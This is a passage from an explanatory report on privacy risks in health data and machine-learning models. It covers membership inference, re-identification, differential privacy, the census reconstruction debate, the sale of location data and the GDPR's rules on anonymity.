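The likelihood-ratio attack on the Texas hospital records correctly classified 33 per cent of members as members, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The person running the attack already had the full records of everyone tested, and the attack did not attach a name to any of them. The result therefore does not mean that a third of the patients were re-identified, although a manager could easily read it that way.

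To turn a membership score into a share of people re-identified, the hospital would need to know how many people's records an attacker could get, what share of them are in the data, and how many rows fit each one. In the town example, a true-positive rate of 5 per cent led to about ten correct links among 1,000 patients, or 1 per cent. This assumes that the stranger had the model's inputs for everybody in the town. With a different table, the same score could lead to 50 correct links or none.

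The opposite mistake is to use a table's anonymity as evidence about a model. Suppose the hospital makes its table 5-anonymous by replacing birth dates with age bands and deleting the column that records rare diseases. It then trains the readmission model on the original records, because they give better predictions, and tells its ethics committee that the patients' data is 5-anonymous. The table is 5-anonymous, but the model was trained on records that included Ruth's exact age and her rare heart disease, and it may have memorised both. The table's value of k does not limit what a model trained on the original records can reveal.

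If the hospital trained the model on the 5-anonymous table instead, the model could reveal nothing that the table did not, since anyone with the table could have trained the same model. The patients' membership would still not be protected. Johann and colleagues note that anonymisation typically gives explicit protection only against identity disclosure. If the northern district has exactly five men over ninety, and the table contains a class of five men over ninety from that district, the table is 5-anonymous but still proves that all five men were patients.

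In 2007, Mehmet Ercan Nergiz, Maurizio Atzori and Chris Clifton proposed δ-presence, which limits how confident anyone can be, after seeing a table, that a given person is in it. If a class has k rows in the table and K people in the population, that confidence is k/K. It is 100 per cent for the men over ninety and 2 per cent for Ruth. The hospital can calculate k/K for its table if it can estimate K, but not for a model, which has no classes to count.

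## Which protections work against which risk

The hospital wants to publish its table of 1,000 patients and a readmission model trained on the same people. Most protections reduce either re-identification risk or membership inference risk, but not both, so the hospital could protect the table well and leave the model exposed, or the reverse.

| Protection | Re-identification from the table | Membership inference against the model |
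|---|---|---|
| Coarsening and suppressing values | Lowers the chance of picking the right row | No effect, unless the hospital trains the model on the coarser data |
| Contracts and secure environments | Fewer people can try | Fewer people can query the model |
| Reducing overfitting | No effect | Usually exposes fewer members, with no guarantee for any one person |
| Hiding confidence scores | No effect | Makes attacks slower and weaker |
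| Training on synthetic data | No effect on a table of real rows | Depends on what the generator leaks |
| Differential privacy | Limits singling out, but in practice rules out publishing the real rows | Limits every possible attack |

### Coarsening and suppression

Widening the age bands until Ruth's class has ten rows instead of five would halve a colleague's chance of picking her row. This would not change the readmission model unless the hospital retrained it on the coarser data, which would make its predictions less precise.

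Coarsening also gives the hospital no way to add up the risk from several releases. Suppose it publishes one 5-anonymous table by age band and district, and later another by exact age and region. Ruth's class contains five different diagnoses in each table, but only heart failure appears in both. Anyone who knows she is in both tables can work out her diagnosis, although neither table reveals it alone.

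### Limiting access

A hospital can make recipients of its data sign a contract not to identify anyone. It can also let researchers work only on its own computers, where staff check every result before it leaves. These measures reduce the number of possible attackers and the outside data they can bring, but the records still contain the same facts, so a researcher who can't load a voter list into the secure environment may still recognise a neighbour.

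The hospital can keep a model on its own server and limit the number of queries. With a limit of 100 a day, the stranger would need 500 days to test all 50,000 people in Ruth's town. The limit would not stop Ruth's colleague, who needs only one prediction.

Some newer models almost have to be run on a server rather than released. The two unprotected models tested in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* need the patients' records, or something computed from them, for every prediction. A hospital that releases everything needed to run such a model therefore releases that data too.

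### Changing the model

Reducing overfitting made Jebreel and Sánchez's model both harder to attack and more accurate, but other tests have found a trade-off. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compares several defences on neural networks and reports that regularisation, which penalises large weights, protects members better but lowers accuracy as the penalty grows. A moderate penalty gave the best balance of accuracy, running time and privacy. These results are averages over all records, so they don't show whether a patient as unusual as Ruth is safe.

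Hiding the confidence scores is easier. The hospital's server could answer "likely to return" instead of "65 per cent", which removes the number that the likelihood-ratio attack uses. An attacker can get round this by changing small details in Ruth's record, asking again, and counting how many changes it takes to flip the answer. It usually takes more if the model trained on her record. *TabPATE* reports that an attack of this kind still inferred membership in models that read records as examples. The attack needs many queries per person, so hiding the scores works better with a cap on queries. But without the scores, doctors can no longer tell a risk of 51 per cent from one of 95.

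Another group of defences keeps each record away from the model that answers questions about it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes MIAShield, which trains several models and answers each query using only those that were not trained on the record in question. The weakness seems to be that the server has to recognise Ruth's record when someone asks about her, which it may fail to do if the attacker changes a detail. Distillation, a related method, trains one model on the real patients' data and a second on the first model's predictions.

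The hospital could also train the readmission model on a synthetic table. The model could then reveal nothing about Ruth beyond what the table contains, but the table may still contain information about her, since membership attacks on synthetic data do better than chance for many records. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that synthesis alone does not remove the risks of singling out, linkage or inference, but they think it can in suitable contexts if the generator is differentially private.

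### Differential privacy

The defences described so far work against the attacks that researchers have tried, but a better attack may defeat them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attack can achieve.

As before, D is the hospital's data, D′ the same data without Ruth's record, and A the process that produces the release. A is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outputs,

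Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If both numbers are 0, every output is equally likely with and without Ruth's record, and larger values of ε allow a larger difference. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients, because a program that published one patient's full record, chosen at random from 1,000, would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

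The release has to be partly random to meet this condition. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many patients returned within thirty days, and the true number is 212. Ruth's record can change the count by at most one. The hospital adds a random number from a distribution in which likelihood falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely with Ruth's record as without it. With ε = 1, the published figure is within 3 of the true one about 95 per cent of the time.

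To train a model with differential privacy, a hospital limits how much any one record can change the weights at each step, adds noise to the step, and tracks the total privacy loss.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let O be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to flag Ruth as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

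true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attack can flag members more than 2.72 times as often as non-members. If the base rate is 2 per cent, the chance that a flagged person is a member is at most

(0.02 × 2.72) / (0.02 × 2.72 + 0.98) = 5.3 per cent

The stranger's attack on the unprotected model raised the chance that Ruth is in the table to 51 per cent, which raised the chance of linking her to her row from 0.4 to about 10 per cent. With ε = 1, the chance of a correct link would rise only to about 1 per cent. The colleague who already knows that Ruth is in the table still has a 20 per cent chance of linking her to her row, because noise in the model does not change the table.

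The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. An attacker's confidence can rise from a base rate of 2 per cent to 53 per cent at ε = 4, and to 99.8 per cent at ε = 10.

Two further properties make differential privacy easier to manage than coarsening. Nothing anyone computes from a protected release can weaken the guarantee, so the hospital can draw as many synthetic patients as it likes from a protected generator. The total privacy loss from separate releases is also at most the sum of their ε values. If the hospital trains a new model every year with ε = 1, a patient who is in the data for five years has a total ε of at most 5.

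### One limit for several attacks

A limit on the strongest membership inference attack also limits singling out, attribute inference (such as learning someone's diagnosis) and reconstruction of a whole record. The proof by Kulynych and colleagues holds even for an attacker who knows everybody else's record.

For any false-positive rate α, let f(α) be the smallest share of members that the best possible membership test misses. That test therefore finds a share 1 − f(α). If "baseline" is the attacker's chance of success without the release, then

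chance of success with the release ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

If an attacker who has not seen the model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing Ruth's diagnosis correctly, a model trained without her record can't improve that chance. The attacker can turn the guess into a membership test, as Yeom and colleagues did. The test's false-positive rate is then at most 20 per cent, and its true-positive rate is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly when her record is in the training data. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 limits the true-positive rate of any membership test to 2.72 times its false-positive rate, so the attacker's chance is at most 2.72 × 20, or about 54 per cent.

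Kulynych and colleagues applied the result to the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which had ε = 10.6. For the same noise, a standard analysis using ε alone allows an attacker's chance of success to rise by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case, a more careful method allows 73 points, and their method allows 52. Using the whole of f gives a lower figure because ε reflects only the worst part of the curve.

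For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the estimated gain in accuracy over the best guess without the release is under 0.001 percentage points. The gain would be small even if the release had no protection, because always guessing "no" is already right 99.99 per cent of the time, which leaves at most 0.01 points to gain. An attacker who has to pick the right answer from 10,000 equally likely ones has much more to gain. If the census noise behaves roughly like Gaussian noise added once, with the same 52-point worst case, that attacker's chance of being right could rise from 0.01 to about 1 per cent.

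Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline, and recommend using the worst-case figure for high-risk releases such as public models.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from inferring things about Ruth that they could infer equally well without her record, such as a high risk of readmission given her sex, age and blood results.

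The guarantee also applies to the unit the organisation chose, often a row. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* assumes that each person has one row. If Ruth has four rows from four admissions, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row is only ε = 4 for her, and the stranger's 2 per cent could rise to 53 per cent instead of 5.3. A hospital should therefore calculate ε per patient, or limit how many rows each patient can contribute.

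Software mistakes can also make the guarantee worthless. The same paper lists errors in adding up the privacy loss, noise on the wrong scale and subtle bugs as known causes. The researchers verified the main steps of their own guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They note that this does not verify the program itself, which they tested separately by trying to attack it.

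At large values of ε, a release may be safer than its guarantee implies. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which models with ε above 10 resisted practical reconstruction attacks. The evidence that such a model is safe comes from the failed attacks, much as it does for a model without any guarantee.

### The cost in accuracy

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* reports that differential privacy with ε = 2.38 was the strongest defence in its tests on neural networks. It cut the attack's AUC to 50.36 per cent, barely above guessing, but significantly reduced the model's accuracy and lengthened training.

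For tabular data, the broadest recent comparison is *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, which covers 33 public datasets at six privacy levels. It introduces PrivTab, a model pretrained on millions of simulated tables, and compares it with a logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained from scratch with differential privacy. PrivTab compresses real records into a short summary, limits what each row can contribute, adds noise, and makes all its predictions from the summary.

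The privacy level, μ, limits how well an attacker can distinguish data containing Ruth's record from data with another record in its place. The attacker can do no better than they could at distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The table shows what three of the levels allow if an attack has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| μ | Description in the study | Most members an attack can find | Chance that a flagged person is a member, at a 2% base rate |
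|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Strong | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | Moderate | 0.36% | 6.8% |
| 1.6 | Weak | 6.8% | 58% |

PrivTab was more accurate than both rivals under strong and moderate privacy guarantees. The neural network, which used conventional private training, matched it only under weak ones. At μ = 1.6, the guarantee would permit an attack slightly better than the one the stranger used on Ruth.

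PrivTab also took about 30 seconds of computing for the whole comparison, against roughly 130 hours for the neural network and 400 for the logistic regression. Much of that time went on trying out settings, which uses up privacy because each trial draws on the patients' data. Scaling the columns also uses up privacy, since a column's highest value may belong to one identifiable patient. A separate test avoided this by using a language model to guess sensible ranges from public descriptions of the columns. On four of five datasets, this worked about as well as the real ranges.

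Better calculations of how much noise to add can recover some accuracy without weakening the protection. With their formula, Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20 per cent less noise to protect a text classifier, and its accuracy rose from 52 to 70 per cent. Both noise levels limited the attacker's gain to 15 percentage points.

Noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count of 212 readmissions, but it makes a count of four patients with Ruth's disease useless. PrivTab adds the same amount of noise however many rows it reads, so a small clinic's results lose more accuracy than a large hospital's. Limiting each record's influence during training most affects unusual patients, whose records would otherwise change the model's weights the most. This protects Ruth by preventing the model from learning much from her record, but it probably also makes the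 model's predictions worse for people like her.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The argument over whether noise is worth the loss of accuracy has been fiercest over the US census. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single blocks, which can have only one resident. To protect people, it swapped the locations of some households before compiling the statistics, and otherwise relied on aggregation. It was far more cautious with individual records, releasing only a 10 per cent sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

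In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the first of three tables shows that the only resident is white, the second that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and the third that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers treated every count in 34 sets of tables as an equation and had a computer find a set of records that satisfied them all.

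They also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages in 38 groups, only one solution was possible in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Outsiders can do the same calculation from public data, so they can tell which of their rebuilt records exactly match the Bureau's file. The Bureau had already exchanged the locations of some households in that file, so a few records were in the wrong place.

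The researchers then matched the rebuilt records to commercial databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to try to infer each person's race and ethnicity. They made 166 million matches, of which 41 per cent were correct. Guessing that everyone belonged to the most common group in their block would have been right 46 per cent of the time. With near-perfect data on names and ages, 78 per cent of matches were correct, compared with 77 per cent for guessing.

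On average, the attack did no better than guessing, as critics had already objected. Abowd and colleagues reply that some people are still at risk. The guessing rule is always wrong about people whose race and ethnicity differ from those of most of their neighbours. In the blocks with only one solution, 3.4 million such people were also the only person of their sex and age group. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity correctly 95 per cent of the time, and it could do so only because their own answers were in the tables.

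Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, also objected to the Bureau's earlier results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities, so a match from any one proves nothing. The later calculation largely answers this, since 97 million people have only one possible record. Across the whole country, any other solution could differ from the true file in at most 20.1 per cent of records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), which defends the Bureau, adds that Muralidhar's own test left out important tables.

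*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) tests another attack, which ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. It finds that the ranking does not help re-identify people or learn their attributes, and concludes that the loss of accuracy from differential privacy is unjustified. The finding about the ranking may be right, but it does not affect the result for the 3.4 million.

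The experiment is good evidence that the 2010 protections failed for about 1 per cent of the population. It is weaker evidence of serious harm, because neighbours often know a person's race. Abowd and colleagues point out that census answers also reveal whether a child is adopted or a couple is same-sex, but they did not try to reconstruct those answers.

The researchers report that the alternatives to noise either left people exposed or damaged the figures too much for redrawing voting districts, but some of them worked for the agency that had chosen the noise. Other researchers have criticised its effects, and *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) cites work that found disproportionate errors for rural and non-white populations.

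### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise in statistics published by the Bureau and by the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping households' locations, so the Bureau can't simply return to its 2010 methods. Outside researchers working in its secure data centres may still use noise in their own reports.

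North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), notes that the order banning noise gave no reason for the change, though officials have since said that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain. The complaint is fair, since the method's guarantee takes several formulas to state. But Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-off between detail and confidentiality remains without noise. The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression remove most detail for small areas and groups, the same ones whose figures noise distorts. Researchers who add up many small areas may lose more from the ban, because random errors largely cancel out in a total but missing figures do not.

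The order has already delayed figures from the annual American Community Survey. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that businesses, charities and universities then asked the commerce secretary to postpone the order.

Coarser tables may not stop reconstruction either, since Abowd and colleagues rebuilt records from tables that were already aggregated. When they left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people with only one possible record fell from 97 million to 83 million. The Census Bureau would have to remove much more to protect everyone, and it has not yet said what it will cut. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and outsiders could try the same attack on it.

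## What the attacks mean for the people in the data

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually to show that a risk existed. There are far fewer recorded cases of someone re-identifying a person and using the result against them, and the clearest is that of an American priest.

### The priest's phone

Jeffrey Burrill resigned in 2021 as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, a post that in effect made him the country's highest-ranking cleric below the bishops. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, then reported in *USCCB gen sec Burrill resigns after sexual misconduct allegations* (2021) that he had visited gay bars and private homes between 2018 and 2020 while using Grindr, a dating app whose users are mostly gay men.

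The Pillar's evidence about Burrill was a commercial dataset with no names in it. Apps send a phone's location to advertising companies along with a number that identifies the phone, and data vendors sell the records. The Tablet's *Website that used data to out senior US Catholic* describes how The Pillar found Burrill's phone by comparing these locations with information it already had about his phone, his home address and his relatives' addresses. A phone that keeps returning to a man's home, his office and his relatives' homes is almost certainly his, so the rest of its record shows where else he went.

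Burrill sued Grindr in 2024. In his *Complaint for Damages*, he alleges that the company promised to protect users' data while letting advertising partners sell it. He says the article destroyed his reputation, made him lose his post and caused him severe distress. He also objects that it hinted at contact with minors. The archbishop who announced the resignation had told the other bishops that the allegations shared with them included no misconduct with minors, according to The Advocate's *Top US Catholic Church Admin Resigns After Grindr Usage Allegations*. A jury will probably never hear the case. In April 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent it to private arbitration because Burrill had accepted Grindr's terms by pressing a button, according to Inquirer's *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025).

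Other priests were probably affected too. Boorstein and Kelly (2023) reported in the Washington Post that a Denver nonprofit had bought app data that identified priests who used gay dating apps, and had shared it with bishops around the country. The group spent $4 million, according to Axios' *Denver-based Catholic nonprofit bought LGBTQ dating and hookup app data* (2023).

Vendors still sell such location data. Reporters from the German broadcaster BR, the news site Netzpolitik.org and their partners obtained free samples covering millions of phones, the latest from July 2025, and found the movements of EU and NATO staff in them. The European Commission then tightened its guidance, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. In January 2025 the data broker Gravy Analytics disclosed that an intruder had taken files from its cloud storage, which may have exposed the locations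 of millions of people, according to Biometric Update's *Breach exposes privacy risk from de-anonymization of location data*. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, tried the method itself by estimating home and work addresses for 800,000 phones, as its staff describe in *WhereUAt*. Some of the estimates were wrong, partly because many people were working from home at the time.

These more recent cases are evidence of exposure, but they do not show that anyone has used the data as Burrill's accusers did. A blackmailer or an intelligence service, however, would have no reason to announce such use.

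### What the reviews count

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues published the first systematic count of real attacks, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, in 2011. They screened about 1,500 articles and kept only those in which someone had re-identified people, excluding attacks on genetic data. They found 14 attacks, 11 of them by researchers demonstrating or testing a risk.

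Two of the other attacks informed court judgments. New York Times reporters carried out the last one. In 2006 they named a woman from the searches that the internet company AOL had published under code numbers. Her searches included her town and her own name. AOL's chief technology officer left the company, and AOL dismissed the person responsible for the release.

On average, the attacks re-identified 26 per cent of records, and those on health data 34 per cent. The second figure is easy to misread. Five of the six health attacks reported how many records they covered:

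| Attack on health data | Records | Re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer registry, by an expert witness | 20 | 18 |
| US researchers, 2006 | 550 | 79% |
| Canadian researcher, 2009 | 3,510 | 1 |
| US health department's test | 15,000 | 2 |
| Governor Weld | 135,000 | 1 |

Neither way of averaging the five rates gives the risk to an average patient. The plain average is 34 per cent, because two small studies with very high rates count as much as three large ones with rates near zero. Pooling the records instead gives about 0.3 per cent, which is too low because Sweeney was looking for only one man among the 135,000.

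Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that its holders had protected to a recognised standard. One matched a sample of the UK census to a household survey and identified few people. The other, the health department's test, had a success rate of 0.013 per cent. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence mostly showed that badly protected data is easy to re-identify, and that there was too little evidence to settle how well good protection works.

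That seems right, although the lead author had a stake in the answer. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that he had founded the anonymisation firm Privacy Analytics.

The published record is also incomplete, because criminals will not report their successful attacks and researchers may not write up attempts that failed. El Emam and colleagues mention a story about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry, but nobody seems to have verified it.

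Newer reviews are less reassuring about de-identification methods. Jane Henriksen-Bulmer and Sheridan Jeary found in 2016 that almost three quarters of the successful attacks they counted had happened since 2009, and that most combined several datasets. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues stressed in their 2024 review that traditional de-identification works poorly on detailed modern data. Both reviews rely mainly on researchers' demonstrations, and none of the reviews shows how often someone like Ruth is harmed.

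### Being on the list

Membership inference can harm people whose presence in a dataset is secret. Jebreel and colleagues call this a confidential context, and give mental health studies as an example. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patient register to predict who will drop out of treatment, using age, working hours, sleep and family situation. A woman's former husband knows these details about her. He may also know whether she stopped going out on Tuesday evenings in the spring, which would suggest whether she dropped out if she was a patient. If the model's prediction for her is unusually confident, he has some evidence that she was a patient, which he could use in a dispute over custody of their children.

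An attacker may also be wrong about who is in the data. In the earlier example of the employer and the HIV study, most of the people flagged had never taken part. No assessment of the study's privacy risk would count them, but the employer would treat them with the same suspicion as the actual participants.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using membership inference against a predictive model to harm a person. The experiments that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed used research datasets, such as photographs and shopping records. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang also knew of no real attack on synthetic data when they wrote *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (2022), though all three worked for a company that makes such data.

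It is debatable how reassuring the lack of known cases is. The husband's query looks like any other the clinic's server receives, so nobody would notice the attack, whereas Burrill's case became known because the people who traced him published the result. Still, the most likely explanation is that the attack is rarely worth the trouble for someone who already holds most of the target's record.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acted on the risk in genetic data without waiting for someone to be harmed. It had been openly publishing average genetic data for many disease studies when Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that such averages can reveal who contributed to them. The NIH withdrew the averages that August and required researchers to apply for access. Scientists lost easy access to results they used every day, although an attacker would have needed a detailed genetic profile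 of the target, which few outsiders had at the time.

In 2018 the NIH reopened access to most of the averages but kept the restriction for studies marked as sensitive, for example because they concern a stigmatised condition or a small, isolated population. This distinction is sensible because the risk depends on what membership would reveal about a person, which can be harmless for a study of height but dangerous for one of schizophrenia.

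### Why an average hides the people most at risk

Unusual people tend to be more exposed to both attacks. Few others in a table share their quasi-identifiers, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) is one of many works to note that the training records a model leaks are often outliers.

Suppose 20 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are like Ruth, with rare diseases and unusual details, and the other 980 are ordinary. The rates below are invented but plausible, and apply at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

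| | 20 unusual patients | 980 others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table that fit the patient | 1 | 20 | |
| Chance that a colleague picks the right row | 100% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Chance that a membership attack finds the patient | 90% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Both averages look acceptable, and the first is under the 0.09 threshold that medicines regulators use. A hospital that reported only these averages would not learn that 20 people have almost no protection.

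The risks from membership inference and re-identification also multiply. Before the attack, a stranger might put the chance that a given resident is in the table at 2 per cent. If the membership attack flags an unusual patient, that chance rises to 95 per cent, and the chance of a correct link is also 95 per cent because only one row fits. If it flags an ordinary patient, the chance of a correct link is 0.3 per cent.

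The two attacks don't always expose the same people. A woman with strange blood results but a very common age and postcode would be exposed to an attack on the model but not to one on the table. Domingo-Ferrer points out that some researchers test models by planting random strings in the training data, and that these tests exaggerate the risk to typical records because the strings are outliers. He is right about typical records, but the tests may be a fair guide to the risk for someone with an unusual record, like Ruth.

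Exposure also depends on who is looking. Burrill's trace was no more distinctive than his neighbours', but his post made someone want to find it, and his addresses were easy to learn. Journalists are in a similar position, since a phone's record can reveal whom they met. In a 2026 special report, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) recalls how New York Times writers easily traced a Washington Post journalist in data on 12 million phones. Most people's traces will interest nobody, but a divorce or a lawsuit can give someone a reason to look.

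### Relatives who never took part

Ruth's heart disease is inherited. If she got it from a parent who carried a single faulty copy of a gene, each of her brothers and sisters has a 50% chance of carrying it too. A colleague who finds her row therefore also learns something about her brother, even though his record was never in the table and nobody asked for his consent.

Genetic membership tests can also give high scores to a member's close relatives. A parent, child or sibling shares about half of a member's variable DNA, so the member's contribution pulls the published averages about half as far towards the relative. In the earlier example with 50,000 SNPs, a member scored 7.5 on Homer's test. The member's child would score about 3.7, and only about one unrelated outsider in 10,000 would score that high by chance. Someone who has Ruth's brother's DNA from a family-history website, but not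 hers, could thus infer that a close relative of his was in a heart disease study.

Relatives' DNA can also help identify the person behind an anonymous genome. Sons inherit their father's Y chromosome and, in many countries, his surname. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues used this to recover surnames from genomes published without names, by searching public genealogy databases for men with a matching Y chromosome. Removing a participant's own details cannot prevent this, because the match may come from a distant cousin, without either man knowing of the other.

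### Proving that a model used your data

People can also use membership inference to investigate whether a model was trained on their own data. A photographer may want to know whether a company trained an image generator on their pictures, or a patient whether a firm used their records without permission. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers a common type of image generator, presents this as a legitimate use but warns that a negative result does not prove that the data was not used in training.

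Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a positive result cannot prove that a large commercial model was trained on a particular picture. A photographer who wants to convince a judge has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the company had not used the picture. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without the picture. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining the model would cost far too much.

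The usual substitute is to try the test on pictures that the model cannot have seen, such as newer ones. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. Newer pictures differ from older ones in ways unrelated to membership, the flaw that inflated earlier results on language models. The test's error rate on other pictures may also be a poor guide to its error rate on the picture in question. Suppose that models trained without a particular picture still fit it well half the time, by chance, but always fit other unseen pictures badly. Trying the test on the others would suggest that it never wrongly identifies a picture as training data, when it does so half the time for this picture.

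Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts does not solve the problem. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne as likely as Harry Potter, a model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it had trained on reviews and fan sites.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that the attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagined an auditor presenting such a test in court, where the company's lawyer could demonstrate this error to the jury. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for copyright and licensing claims. A high score may show that the model trained on something very similar to the work rather than on the work itself.

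Uncertain attack results hurt individuals in two ways. An employer may act on a weak suspicion, but a court will want much stronger evidence before it finds that a company used that person's record.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds to existing attacks a step that limits the expected share of false accusations among the records flagged. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar guarantee through conformal inference, a method that calibrates a test on examples whose status is known. Both are improvements when the auditor has a good set of known non-members, but they do not fully answer Zhang and colleagues. The guarantee holds only if the target would have looked like those non-members had the company not used it, and an outsider usually cannot check that.

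Zhang and colleagues themselves propose three kinds of proof that avoid the problem. The first is to plant something random before publishing. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in each article, and later ask how likely the model finds that number compared with all the others. If the model never saw the number, then every number had the same chance of being the one the newspaper chose, so

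false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possibilities and k is the rank the true number has to reach. If it comes in the top 1 per cent, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 per cent, whatever else the model trained on. The second proof is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words that a model picks up in training. The third is to make the model reproduce a long passage from a short prompt. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the idea of marking data in advance to computer code, on the grounds that ordinary membership tests carry no guarantee in a real audit.

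The best evidence on what a test can do without such marks comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers repeated the last main training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer has published the data and the recipe. They built 7,814 pairs of similar documents and put one document, chosen at random, from each pair into the training data. The developer's own run, identical apart from these documents, showed how the model would have behaved without them. Zhang and colleagues say a real claimant cannot make this comparison.

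The basic test caught only 3.8 per cent of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A refined version with a separate cut-off for each type of document caught 31.4 per cent. Repetition helped much more, and the test caught most papers that the model had seen four to eight times.

Groups of documents were far easier to detect. With 13 pairs, the test would detect training on a collection four times in five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The researchers needed 14 pairs when they compared the model with a copy trained on the same data in a different order, which an outsider with the recipe could make, and 87 when they had only the published version from before that training stage.

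A novelist with dozens of published stories might be able to make a case that someone with a single blog post could not. But the novelist would also need a comparable set of unpublished stories, chosen by something like a coin toss, and few authors have one. A false-alarm risk of one in twenty is also high for an accusation in court.

Ruth's position is different again because she has one record and cannot hide a random number in her blood results. The hospital's readmission model is small enough for a court's expert to retrain without her record, which removes the main obstacle that Zhang and colleagues describe. But the expert would need the training data to do this, and could then look for her name or code in it.

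## What organisations must show, and what regulators have penalised

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. If the hospital's table is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it and has to tell patients who will receive it, keep it secure and delete it once it has served its purpose. If the table is anonymous, recipients can copy it, sell it or keep it for ever.

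A hospital that wrongly calls a table of patient records anonymous may break the law many times without noticing. Each recipient will probably use the data without a legal basis, and nobody will have thought it necessary to tell the patients.

Anonymising data also falls under the law, because it starts from personal data. According to the EDPB, the hospital has to tell patients that it will anonymise their data, and should keep a record of how it did so and how it tested the result. It should not use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" for data that could still be used to identify a patient.

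### The same data, personal for one holder and anonymous for another

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in EDPS v SRB on the limits of what counts as personal data. The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, describes how the SRB gave each response a random 33-character code, then filtered and grouped the comments. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, according to the law firm Garrigues. Deloitte could not see the registration data that linked people's names to their comments.

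Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled the decision. The Court of Justice set aside that judgment and sent the case back.

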